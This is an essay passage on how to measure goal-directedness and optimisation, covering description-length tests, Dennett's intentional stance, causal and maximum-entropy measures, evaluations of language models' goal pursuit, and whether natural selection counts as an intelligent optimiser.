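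For the size of a single score, the choice of default depends on what we want to measure. One option is to measure how replaceable the human engineer was by considering what would have happened if she had turned down the bridge job. If the firm would have had an 80% chance of finding a colleague who could build one as good, her taking the job scores 0.32 bits. Another is to measure her skill against that of other engineers with the same budget. If only a quarter of them could have matched her bridge, she scores 2 bits. A third is to measure how unlikely the bridge is compared with putting the same steel together at random, which gives an enormous score.

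## Whether the goal is in the system or in the observer

The scores so far all start from a ranking of outcomes, but someone first has to decide whether the system has a goal and what that goal is. When Yudkowsky proposed measuring a mind by its preferences, Robin Hanson replied that we could explain any behaviour as optimising *some* preference unless we limit which preferences we consider. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave the extreme example of a table, which always achieves its goal if that goal is to sit there being a table.

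Hanson added that this doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice. Yudkowsky answered in the comments on *Optimization* that an observer should ascribe a goal only when stating it shortens the full description of what happens. A goal does this if it makes some outcomes more surprising than others before they occur. He thought observers could usually find such goals because most optimisers keep their preferences for much longer than the time between observations, and because similar optimisers, such as humans, tend to want similar things.

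### When a goal shortens the message

Suppose somebody rewires the hut's three switches at random every morning and pins up a new wiring diagram. Each evening, a traveller reads the diagram and picks one of the eight settings. An observer wants to send a friend a record of the settings for 100 evenings, and both have copies of the diagrams.

Listing the settings takes 3 bits per evening, or 300 bits in total. The list has no obvious pattern, because the wiring keeps changing. But suppose the traveller's setting gives 21 °C on 90 of the evenings. The observer could use 20 bits to record the message "wants 21 °C and gets it nine times in ten". With a code based on this message, each success takes 0.15 bits to report and each failure 6.13, for an average of 0.75. The whole record, including the message, then takes about 95 bits. The average saving of 2.25 bits per evening makes up for the length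 of the message by the ninth evening.

A timer that always picks the fifth setting is different. A very short message, "always the fifth", describes its behaviour, and no preference about temperature would predict that behaviour, because the same setting gives a different temperature each night.

An observer could also claim that the traveller wanted exactly the 100 settings that occurred. Stating this goal would take 300 bits, so it would save nothing. The table's goal saves nothing either, because "it stays where it is" is just as short as "it wants to stay where it is".

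This answers Hanson's objection fairly well, but the saving depends on what the observer and the friend already know. Without the wiring diagrams, knowing that the traveller wants 21 °C wouldn't help them predict any of the settings.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of mind on a similar idea. We can take the *physical stance* towards a thing and predict its behaviour from its parts and the laws of physics, or take the *intentional stance* and treat it as a rational agent that acts on beliefs and desires. Dennett held that we may ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour.

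Dennett thought goals were more than useful fictions. In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", he argued that a pattern exists in some data if there is a more efficient description of the data than listing every item, whether or not anybody has found that description. By this standard, the traveller's preference for 21 °C was in the record before the observer noticed it.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples, including a falling stone and a thermostat. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so Newton's laws are the better description. For the thermostat, the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact to which the intentional stance can apply.

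The third example is a game-playing computer, for which Orseau and colleagues choose AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. One of its neural networks plays well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas the description "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the two stances into a calculation. A *device* follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An *agent* chooses its outputs to achieve a goal. If both descriptions are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

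P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

Each M is the probability of the observed behaviour under that description, averaged over all the goals or rules it allows.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a maze containing balloons of four colours. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it, which gives 24 combinations and about 280 trillion possible rules. Described as an agent, it heads for one of the four balloons by the shortest route. Both descriptions allow for some mistakes. The table gives the length of each path's description in bits.

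| Path | As a device | As an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 93.0 | 43.7 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | Device, 92% likely |

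Each bit of difference in description length doubles the odds, so the straight path to the magenta balloon makes an agent more than 900 times as likely as a device. An agent is still the more likely explanation for the slow route to the blue balloon, because a simple reaction to walls and empty squares would be unlikely to get there. The triangle that changes course counts as an agent only if the description allows agents to change goals. Otherwise its path takes 132.9 bits to describe as an agent's, far more than as a device's.

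The calculation is limited because it compares only two descriptions. Neither is useful for the random path, since simply listing 100 moves in four possible directions takes 200 bits, but the calculation still favours the device.

The list of goals also matters. Orseau and colleagues note that one might say the second triangle wants to avoid walls, but the four goals on their list were all balloons. Including wall avoidance might have made the result closer.

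The comparison is harder without a limit on computing time, because a device could then be a program that contains a goal and a planner. Its description would be longer than the agent's by at most a fixed amount, however long the behaviour went on. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time. But the penalty doesn't apply to agents' planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent, and they propose a handicap for agents, such as counting the length of each goal twice. They don't derive the size of this handicap, so it is hard to see why an observer should accept a classification that depends on it.

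### What would happen if actions had other effects

Kenton and colleagues argue that Orseau and colleagues' method could mistake an accident for a goal, because it considers only what a system actually does. For example, a rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. They also point out that if a system makes just one choice between two options, its behaviour is too short for any goal to compress.

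By their own definition, an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. The thermostat discussed earlier does not meet this definition, and neither does the rock, which would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does meet it, because the firm would probably change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

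Kenton and colleagues describe how to test this with a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time, compared with 30% for going left. An experimenter can then change these conditions.

| Change | What a mouse that wants cheese does | What this shows |
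|---|---|---|
| The cheese is usually on the left | Goes left | Its choice depends on where the cheese is |
| The ice usually carries it the opposite way | Goes left | Its choice depends on what its movements achieve |
| Its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese | Stops responding to changes in the ice | It cared about its position only because of the cheese |
| Its choice no longer affects its position | Stops responding to changes in where the cheese is | It had been responding for the sake of the effect |

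The mouse has to know about each change, for example from many trials under the new conditions. If an experimenter secretly moves the cheese once, the mouse's failure to find it proves nothing.

The test brings the two sides of the old disagreement together by treating adjustment as the evidence that a system is steering towards something. But the mouse has to adjust to a change in what its actions achieve, whereas plasticity includes any effect of observations on actions. The mouse doesn't need to acquire a new skill, which Chollet's measure requires. The surgeon who can no longer learn would pass if she cut in a different place after hearing that a patient's heart was on the right.

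### When the adjustment has to happen

The thermostat passed the test only when considered together with its designers. Kenton and colleagues treat *reinforcement learning*, which trains a program by rewarding it, in the same way. After training, the program's policy is usually frozen, so it won't change if its actions start to have different effects. But training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

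The insight is useful, but the definition also covers some odd cases. If a plumber had picked the rock from a heap because it fitted the pipe, the rock and the plumber together would count as an agent, although only the plumber did any adjusting. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* noticed that *gradient descent*, the procedure that trains a neural network by repeatedly nudging its numbers to reduce its errors, also seems to be an agent by this definition. Altair, who separates agents from other optimisers, agreed that this followed but thought it was far from the ordinary meaning of "agent".

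It seems best to say which part adjusted and when. A builder who runs out of firewood changes her plan that afternoon, whereas the thermostat's designer did the adjusting years before anyone switched it on. Both explanations of why the house is warm refer to a goal, but only the builder's ability to adjust helps us predict what will happen when the heater breaks in an unexpected way.

### Predicting choices better than chance

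Kenton and colleagues' test gives only a yes or no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) found that the answer also depends on which variables the observer labels as rules of the world and which as events within it. The same mouse, with the same causes and effects, can count as an agent under one labelling and not under another.

Their alternative, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. For one decision, in bits,

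MEG = the largest average, over all β, of log₂ π_β(choice) − log₂(1/*n*).

Here *n* is the number of options, and the average is over the choices the system actually makes. The policy π_β gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). It chooses at random when β is zero, and chooses the best option more reliably as β grows. Of all the policies that achieve the goal equally well, π_β is the most random, so using it requires no assumption about the system except how successful the system is.

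Suppose a mouse can smell whether the cheese is to its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of the mouse's choice also gives 80% to the side with the cheese. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the side the mouse chooses is 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or −0.72, compared with −1 for predicting by coin toss. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.28 bits.

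| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG, bits | Average optimisation power, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.2 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 |

Luck can raise a system's optimisation power, but in the long run it does not raise its MEG. But a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high on MEG as one that always finds it, since both are equally unlikely to be behaving by accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark results worse than chance.

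Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because half the value of β then gives the same predictions. The score is zero for any goal that the system can't influence. For a series of decisions, the measure adds up the gains in prediction.

An observer who doesn't know the system's goal can try many goals and keep the one that best predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the observer needn't try goals far in the future. If the system's choices can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the system will appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's.

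They tested the measure in a small simulated grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. With one goal square, a perfect policy scored 37.8 in natural-log units for the true goal. Adding goal squares made the task easier, and success is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies would succeed. The score fell to 21.4 with two squares and 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four.

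When the observer had to find the goal, the score stayed between 32 and 36 however many squares there were. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted a narrower goal than its actual one. A high score can therefore show that an agent is pursuing a goal without showing exactly which goal it is.

The rock remains a problem. Suppose a rock could have been any of eight sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe. If we treat its size as a decision, a rock of the right size scores the full 3 bits. But if we try that rock in pipes of eight equally common widths, it blocks only one in eight, as a rock of random size would, and its score falls to 0. This is a good reason to combine the measure with Kenton and colleagues' changes to the world, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest.

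Hanson's objection applies again if the observer chooses the wrong variables. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces wouldn't be very informative.

### Goals given to language models

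A language model's instructions can supply the goal, which leaves the question of how hard the model pursues it. Poor results might only mean that the model lacks ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

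For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would average 15 cm, and full use of the model's abilities would average 17 cm. If the model averages 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

To estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, Everitt and colleagues first tested each ability separately. In one test, a model had to estimate a block's height from measurements with random errors, and could take as many measurements as it liked. They then simulated how tall a tower the model would build if it always measured that well. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of equal height and building the towers despite random errors and distractions.

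They tested eight models in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but most models fell clearly short on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before moving on.

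The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and the order was mostly the same for how often they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its result, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

These models are much older than GPT-6 Astra, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but left them out because they kept inventing the environment's replies. A low score is ambiguous because developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short. A model that measures each block only once might not be trying hard to build the tower, or it might be trying hard to finish quickly. Everitt and colleagues accept this ambiguity and compare the models to people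 and animals, who always weigh a task against other aims such as saving energy.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent by changing its environment, much as Kenton and colleagues recommend. The agent coped with changes that left a task equally difficult, and with tasks that required achieving one goal to reach another. Harder tasks and irrelevant objects that looked like goals both affected its behaviour. A system that pursued only its assigned goal should have ignored the lookalikes, so their effect is some evidence that the agent was partly responding to how objects looked.

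The study also looked for information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned, using *probes*, simple programs that try to read particular information from a network's internal activity. Probes can help researchers examine what is inside an agent rather than only its behaviour, though the agent may not use all the information a probe can read.

### Does agency depend on the frame?

All these methods require an observer to make choices, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that this is unavoidable. It lists four properties required of an agent, including having a boundary with its environment and being the source of its own actions. Whether a system has each property depends on a prior commitment by the observer, and the four commitments together form a *reference frame*. For instance, most systems allow several plausible boundaries, and a system can count as an agent under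 one reasonable choice of causal variables but not under another.

Kenton and colleagues agree that the result of their own test depends on what the observer includes in the model. If the observer leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its final goal, and if the observer leaves out the mouse's decision, the position will look like a decision.

The 2026 paper *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* places the goal in the system, holding that an agent must determine its own goals. It objects that the intentional stance doesn't explain why an action starts, and prefers "agent determinism", a theory that tries to explain how agents initiate their actions. It also adopts an argument from Barandiaran and colleagues that if an agent's boundary existed only because an outside agent drew it, that second agent would need a third to draw its boundary, and so on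 forever.

The regress is less damaging than it looks, because an observer doesn't have to be an agent. For Orseau and colleagues, the observer is a program that compares two probabilities.

A better realist argument is that a system's goals can help cause its actions. *Active Inference* requires an agent's beliefs and desires to cause its actions, because otherwise they would not explain them. In a chess program that plans, the goal of checkmate helps to select each move. A giant table of stored moves might play identically without containing any such goal, even though its builder had one. We could predict both equally well by assuming that they want to win, but this would explain only the program's moves, because only the program contains that goal.

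Someone who thinks agency depends on the frame could reply that even this requires deciding which parts of the program count as its goal. That is true, but it doesn't make the answer arbitrary. A train's speed also depends on the frame, yet passengers and people on the platform can agree about when it will arrive. However, physics has rules for converting measurements between frames, and nobody has agreed on similar rules for agency. The claim that a goal is "in" a system is therefore strongest when many reasonable choices of variables lead to the same goal.

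### Experiments that could separate the views

We can distinguish the mouse from the rock by changing what actions achieve and seeing which one adapts. This test can't show whether Dennett or a realist is right, because both would expect the mouse to adapt. They disagree about systems that behave the same way but differ inside.

One experiment would be to alter the part of the system that seems to store the goal. In the chess program, changing the few lines that define a win should make it play well towards a new end, even in positions it has never encountered. Getting the same result from the table would require rewriting nearly every entry. If one small change redirects behaviour in many new situations, that is good evidence that a stored goal causes the behaviour. Levin's two-headed flatworms provide this kind of evidence, because altering a voltage pattern changed what pieces of the worms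 grew into.

Turning the dial also redirects a thermostat, so the experiment can locate a goal without showing that the goal is the system's *own*. To show that, the realist would have to find out what sets the goal and whether the system can revise it without anyone's help.

Several teams could test how much a system's apparent goal depends on the observer by studying the same system with different boundaries and variables, then predicting what it will do under conditions none of them has seen. If they name different goals but predict equally well, the choice between those goals is up to the observers. If one goal consistently predicts best whichever variables the teams start from, it would be hard to attribute that goal to the observers.

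### Which of the seven have goals?

The ball is like the falling stone, because physics predicts its path better than a wish to reach the bottom.

No goal helps to predict the random walker's steps, so its MEG is zero. Orseau and colleagues' method would probably classify it as a device, because the method has no better category for it.

A thermostat that switches correctly every time has the highest possible MEG for keeping the room comfortable. But if the heater cools the room half the time and the thermostat does not adjust for this, its score falls to zero. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the goal belongs to the thermostat and its designers together.

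The bacterium is a similar case, since the rule "turn less often while the sugar is increasing" is about as short as the goal "it wants sugar". If sugar became poisonous and the bacterium kept following its inherited rule, it would swim towards the poison, so the bacterium by itself would fail the test.

Yudkowsky thought that observers could infer that evolution has stable preferences, just as they could with aliens. Whether natural selection would pass a test like the mouse's depends on what we count as its actions.

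The intentional stance is most useful for describing the chess program, because its goal is much shorter to state than its code. If the rules changed so that the first player to lose their king won, a program that reads the rules and plans from them would adapt at once, while a frozen network like AlphaGo's would play for the old goal until somebody retrained it.

The human engineer passes easily, because she will change the design if someone tells her that the steel is weaker than she thought. Her goal is harder to identify, since she would design much the same bridge whether she wanted a sound bridge, her fee or the admiration of other engineers. An experimenter could find out more by paying her in full before she starts, so that her fee no longer depends on the design.

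## Whether natural selection counts as intelligent

Natural selection is the hardest of the seven cases because it has no foresight, yet it has produced eyes and wings that look engineered. Under some definitions, it is a powerful optimiser. Others exclude it, or can't be applied to it until someone specifies its goal and actions. Before choosing between them, we need to know which part of evolution does the optimising.

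### Variation, drift and selection

Mutation and the shuffling of parents' genes produce *variation*, useful or not. *Drift* occurs when luck changes how common a variant is, as when lightning kills the fastest fox. *Selection* occurs when some variants leave more offspring because of their effects.

Suppose one fox in a population of 100 has a new mutation. If the mutation has no effect, it has a 1% chance of spreading to every fox by drift. According to Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a useful mutation's chance of spreading this far is about twice its advantage, so one that gives its bearers 3% more young has about a 6% chance. It still dies out by chance about 94% of the time. Selection accounts only for the increase from 1% to 6%.

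*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) measures selection by this kind of comparison. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to calculate how far selection shifts the probabilities away from those that mutation and drift alone would produce. For the fox's mutation, the shift is about 0.08 bits. If selection instead determines exactly which of the four DNA letters occupies each of *n* positions, it contributes 2*n* bits. The letters in the remaining positions would probably differ if evolution ran again.

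Evolution without selection is a better default than most of the earlier cases have, because it is a real process that biologists can model. By this measure selection does the optimising, although it can't do any without variation. If all the foxes had the same genes, which of them survived wouldn't affect the next generation's genes.

### A phrase of 28 characters

The biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated the power of repeated selection in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a program that produced a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". The line has 28 characters, each either one of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27²⁸, or about 10⁴⁰, possible phrases. Finding the right one amounts to 133 bits. Dawkins's program started with a random phrase, made many copies with occasional errors, kept the copy most like the target and repeated the process. It found the line in a few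 dozen generations.

If such a program makes 100 copies in each of 50 generations, it tries 5,000 phrases. The best of 5,000 random phrases would typically have only six characters right. Choosing one copy in 100 can add at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, per generation, so any program of this kind would need at least about 20 generations to find the line reliably. The program that makes 5,000 tries would have a search efficiency of about 36, far above the flatworm's 21, although it needs only a few lines of code.

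Dawkins warned that the example is misleading because the program compares each phrase with a distant target. Natural selection has no such target. An early version of an eye spreads only if it helps the animals that have it, whether or not it resembles a later eye.

The program also benefits from a scoring rule that rewards each correct letter regardless of the others. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) use the *NK* model to explain what can happen without such a rule. In this model, the effect of one position in the genome can depend on what is at other positions. If the positions don't interact, the population eventually reaches the best possible genome. But if each of the *L* positions interacts with every other, the population gets stuck after about ln(3*L* − 1) improvements.

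For a bacterium with five million positions in its genome, that is about 17 improvements, which leaves nearly all of the genome as random as at the start. But any further single change would make the bacterium less fit. A biologist who counted two bits for each position that selection now protects would therefore credit selection with ten million bits, though selection produced almost none of them.

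The weasel program shows that cumulative selection can be powerful, but not how powerful it is in nature, because real genes interact with some other genes but not all.

### Slow, wasteful and sometimes circular

Yudkowsky regards natural selection as a real optimiser, but a stupid one because it uses so much time and material. *Evolutions Are Stupid* gives the average time for a successful mutation to spread through a population of *N* as 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *s* is the mutation's fitness advantage. A mutation with a 1% advantage would therefore take an average of 2,763 generations to spread through a population of a million.

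The mutation also has to occur. If a particular copying error has a probability of 10⁻⁸ per birth, it will happen about once every 100 generations in a population of a million. With an advantage of 3%, only about 6% of these mutations will spread, so the average wait for a successful one is about 1,700 generations. A second mutation that helps only in combination with the first can hardly spread until the first is common. Yudkowsky notes that a human programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

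The comparison is fair for a mechanism whose parts have to evolve one after another, but less fair as a measure of everything evolution does, because thousands of mutations may be spreading through the same population at once.

Yudkowsky also points out that selection doesn't always rank gene variants consistently. Variant A may displace B, B displace C, and C displace A, for instance because each does well only when a particular rival is common. *Optimization* concludes that we can't interpret a system as optimising while it follows such a cycle. This is a problem for describing those variants, but not necessarily for describing the whole animal. A population's colouring could keep cycling while its kidneys steadily improved.

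### Learning to evolve

Some biologists reply that evolution has improved its own methods. Sexual reproduction combines useful mutations from different parents, and some organisms mutate more often under stress. Biologists study such changes as the evolution of *evolvability*, the capacity to produce useful variation. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* accepts sex and the invention of cells as examples but calls them rare. Yudkowsky thinks a good programmer would come up with such ideas within ten minutes.

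Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry made a stronger case in "How Can Evolution Learn?" (2016), which treats evolution as a form of learning. In the simplest parallel, selection changes a variant's share of a population in the same way that Bayes' rule changes the probability of a hypothesis. Suppose 10% of a population has a variant that leaves 1.5 times as many offspring as the alternative. In the next generation, its share will be 0.15/(0.15 + 0.9), or 14.3%. Bayes' rule gives the same result for a hypothesis that starts with a probability of 10% and makes the evidence 1.5 times as likely as its rival does. The computer scientist Chris Watkins, in *Precision of adaptation*, calls evolution without sex nature's number one learning algorithm, and evolution with sex its number two.

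The parallel is too broad to settle much, because a population could update its frequencies correctly and still produce its variants blindly. Watson and Szathmáry make a more interesting argument about genes that regulate other genes. If selection repeatedly favours animals whose left and right legs match, it will also favour regulatory links that make the legs grow together. A later mutation that lengthens one leg will then tend to lengthen the other too. The links reflect which combinations worked before, much as a neural network strengthens connections between units that are active together. They can also help produce new combinations that follow the old pattern.

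This is probably the best answer to Wang, who excludes natural selection from intelligence because its variations don't arise from experience. The mutations are still random, but past selection has shaped what they do to the body. Like any learner, such a network helps only if the future resembles the past. Simulations have shown that selection can build networks like this, but not how often it has done so in nature.

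### How fast selection gathers information

If evolution learns, we can ask how fast it gains information. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura measured genetic information by how unlikely it was to arise by chance. By this measure, a population gains 10 bits when selection spreads a gene variant from one in 1,024 individuals to all of them.

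The biologist J. B. S. Haldane found that the number of deaths needed to spread a variant doesn't depend on how strong selection is. In the simplest case, the variant in this example needs about 6.9 times as many deaths as the population has members, whether the spread takes ten generations or ten thousand. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) reports Kimura's observation that this ratio of deaths to population size is exactly the information gained. Dividing 6.9 by ln 2 converts it from nats to about 10 bits.

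Later researchers reached very different limits, mainly because they made different assumptions.

| Researcher | Bits gained per generation | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura | About 0.29, as an estimate | Variants replace one another at a typical rate, with no role for chance |
| Worden | At most log₂(*N*/2), with *N* offspring per pair | Counts only information that shows in observable traits |
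| MacKay, without recombination | About 1 | Every good position in the genome adds equally to fitness |
| MacKay, with recombination | Of the order of √*G*, for a genome of *G* bits | The same, with genes from two parents |
| Hledík and colleagues | At most *kN* times the cost of selection, with *N* individuals | Allows for chance; *k* is 2 if selection acts on both parents and 1 without sex |

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript*, Worden (2022) defends his 1995 limit on how fast natural selection can add information to a species' traits. A species with only blue eyes has one more bit of this information than a species split evenly between blue and brown. If each pair has 16 offspring and two survive to breed, selection can add at most log₂ 8, or 3 bits, per generation across all traits. Worden expects the brain's share to be less than one bit. Over two million years, or about 100,000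 human generations, selection could then have added at most about 12 kilobytes to the brain's design.

The physicist David MacKay's much higher figure comes from a model in which the population doubles each generation and the fitter half survives. If a genome has 100 million positions, each either good or bad, random genomes average 50 million good positions, with a standard deviation of 5,000. Keeping the fitter half raises the average by about 4,000. Recombination then mixes good positions from different parents, which restores most of the spread and lets the next generation gain almost as much.

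Worden objects that the effects of genes don't simply add up, since one faulty enzyme can stop a whole chain of reactions. He says fitness is at the very least a product of many terms. But MacKay's model uses only the ranking of individuals, and ranking them by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms of its terms. So a product is a problem only if single faults are often fatal. The interactions in the *NK* model are a bigger problem, because a change that is good in one genome can be bad in another.

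More importantly, Worden also objects to how MacKay counts information. A gain of 4,000 good positions is not 4,000 bits of optimisation power, because about one random genome in five is at least that good. A typical child therefore scores only 2.2 bits, compared with 1 bit for a typical genome at the start. But the gains build up. If the average rises by 3,000 good positions per generation for 1,000 generations, 53% of positions will be good, which amounts to about 260,000 bits, or an average of 260 per generation. So in this idealised model, selection gains far more than a few bits per generation even by the stricter measure.

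In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky argued that mammals gain at most about one bit of information per generation, and that with one copying error per 100 million DNA letters, selection could maintain only 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes. He then simulated a sexually reproducing population, and the results didn't match his calculation. He added a note withdrawing his figure, though he still thought real species gained information slowly.

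Hledík and colleagues explain why the early limits were too strict. They define the cost of selection as a measure, in bits, of how unequally individuals reproduce. If one individual in 100 carries a mutation and only that individual reproduces, the whole next generation carries it, a gain of 6.6 bits at a cost of 6.6 bits. Much weaker selection can gain up to 100 bits per unit of cost, because less of the cost comes from speeding up the outcome. In one simulation, selection added only 0.088 bits at each of 1,000 positions in the genome, for a total of 88 bits.

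With 10,000 breeding individuals and a cost of 0.03 bits, selection can gain at most 600 bits per generation. A million generations at that rate would fill 10% of the human genome's capacity, although Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened. Even at that rate, selection would gain only 0.06 bits per animal per generation. Natural selection can therefore be much faster than Yudkowsky once calculated and still be very wasteful.

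### Selection and control

Abram Demski suggests a different way to draw the line in *Selection vs Control*, where he argues that "optimisation" covers two kinds of process. A *selection* process can try any option, see how good it is and discard it, and only the final choice matters. A *control* process gets only one path through the world, and each step changes what it can do next. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly into several places and then choose the best. *Control vs Selection* contrasts the missile with a device that could teleport you to any point and back until you found the target.

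A default is easier to choose for a selection process than for a controller, because a selection process has explicit options and an observer can compare its final choice with a random one. To choose a default for a controller, the observer has to imagine courses of action that the controller never took.

The distinction between selection and control doesn't sort the standard cases neatly. A thermostat is a controller that doesn't search. A chess program is a controller during the game because it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by selection among possible continuations. Natural selection tries variants and discards most of them, so Demski calls it a selection process. But he also notes that it resembles control, in which every step counts. A species would die out if it had to go through a million generations of bad designs to reach a good one.

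Demski wonders whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system. That seems right, and it makes the distinction a poor replacement for the concept of intelligence, though more useful for asking where trials take place. *My Naturalistic Awakening* contrasts natural selection, which runs every trial in reality, with reasoning by simulation. An engineer can reject a hundred bridge designs on paper, but natural selection can eliminate a bad wing only after an animal has grown it.

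Even this distinction is not completely sharp. A commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* objected that evolution isn't blind when animals with foresight do the selecting, and that nothing in the definition of evolution requires variation to be random. But when a peahen chooses a mate or a farmer breeds a cow, the foresight belongs to the peahen or the farmer, and most organisms have evolved without mate choice or selective breeding.

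### Organisms that change what selects them

So far the environment has done the selecting and organisms have either passed or failed. The geneticist Richard Lewontin objected to this picture in 1983. He wrote the usual view as

dO/dt = f(O, E), dE/dt = g(E),

where O is the organism and E its environment. The organism changes in response to both, but the environment changes by itself. Lewontin replaced the second equation with dE/dt = g(O, E), because organisms change their surroundings too.

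John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman developed this into a theory of *niche construction* in a 2003 book of that name. They argue that organisms partly create the conditions that later select them and their descendants. Earthworms are one of their examples. Charles Darwin estimated that in many parts of England, worms bring more than ten tons of dry earth to the surface of each acre every year. Earthworms live on land but have kept kidneys suited to a wet environment, much like those of freshwater worms. On this account, they can survive with these kidneys because their burrowing and secretions make it easier to draw water from the soil.

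The worms change their surroundings, like the person who builds a house, whereas an animal that evolved new kidneys would be more like the fox with its coat. But changing the surroundings doesn't require intelligence, as we saw with the spruce tree. Darwin's figure also measures the change in the soil, not the change in selection. To measure the change in selection, biologists would have to compare which worms do best in worked and unworked soil.

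Dawkins's idea of the *extended phenotype* suggests that no new theory is needed. A gene's effects extend beyond the body, so a beaver's dam is as much an effect of its genes as its teeth are. If better dams help the genes behind them spread, ordinary selection will improve dams. This explains dams well because the family that builds one gets most of the benefit, but it explains soil worked by worms less well because a worm that digs little still benefits from its neighbours' digging. Both sides can agree that worked soil affects later selection but disagree over whether to call this a separate evolutionary process or a consequence of the usual one.

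The ranking of variants can change because of what earlier variants did, as if each phrase in the weasel program altered the line that the next phrase had to match. This matters for the definitions because there may then be no single goal by which to judge the whole history, though an observer can still measure selection's effect in one generation.

### The price of including or excluding it

Any of the definitions could include or exclude natural selection, at a price.

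| Definition | Including natural selection would mean | Excluding it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient cross-domain optimisation | Accepting a ranking that shifts and sometimes goes in circles | Setting a minimum efficiency that nobody has derived |
| Universal intelligence | Treating variants as actions and offspring as rewards | Little, since it already requires an agent that receives rewards |
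| Adaptation through experience | Counting the deaths of some organisms as the experience of a lineage | Ignoring what gene networks retain from past selection |
| Regulation by feedback | Dropping the requirement for a final condition | Nothing |
| Robust convergence | Naming a target set for a process that has no fixed target | Insisting on a target that doesn't move |
| Search efficiency | Choosing a goal and a blind search to compare it with | Explaining why cells can navigate a problem space but populations can't |
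| Adapting when actions have different effects | Counting mutations as actions | Requiring the system to learn of the change before it acts |

Definitions that require an agent can easily exclude natural selection, but that requirement may simply presuppose that natural selection isn't intelligent. Excluding it is hardest for Chollet, who counts the training procedure as the intelligent system and the trained network as its product. By the same reasoning, natural selection could be the intelligent system and a fox one of its products. He could accept this and still give natural selection a very low score, because it needs an enormous amount of experience to acquire each skill. To exclude it altogether, he would have to say what a training procedure does that natural selection doesn't. Foresight wouldn't be enough, since many training procedures also improve a program by small steps without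 anticipating where they will lead.
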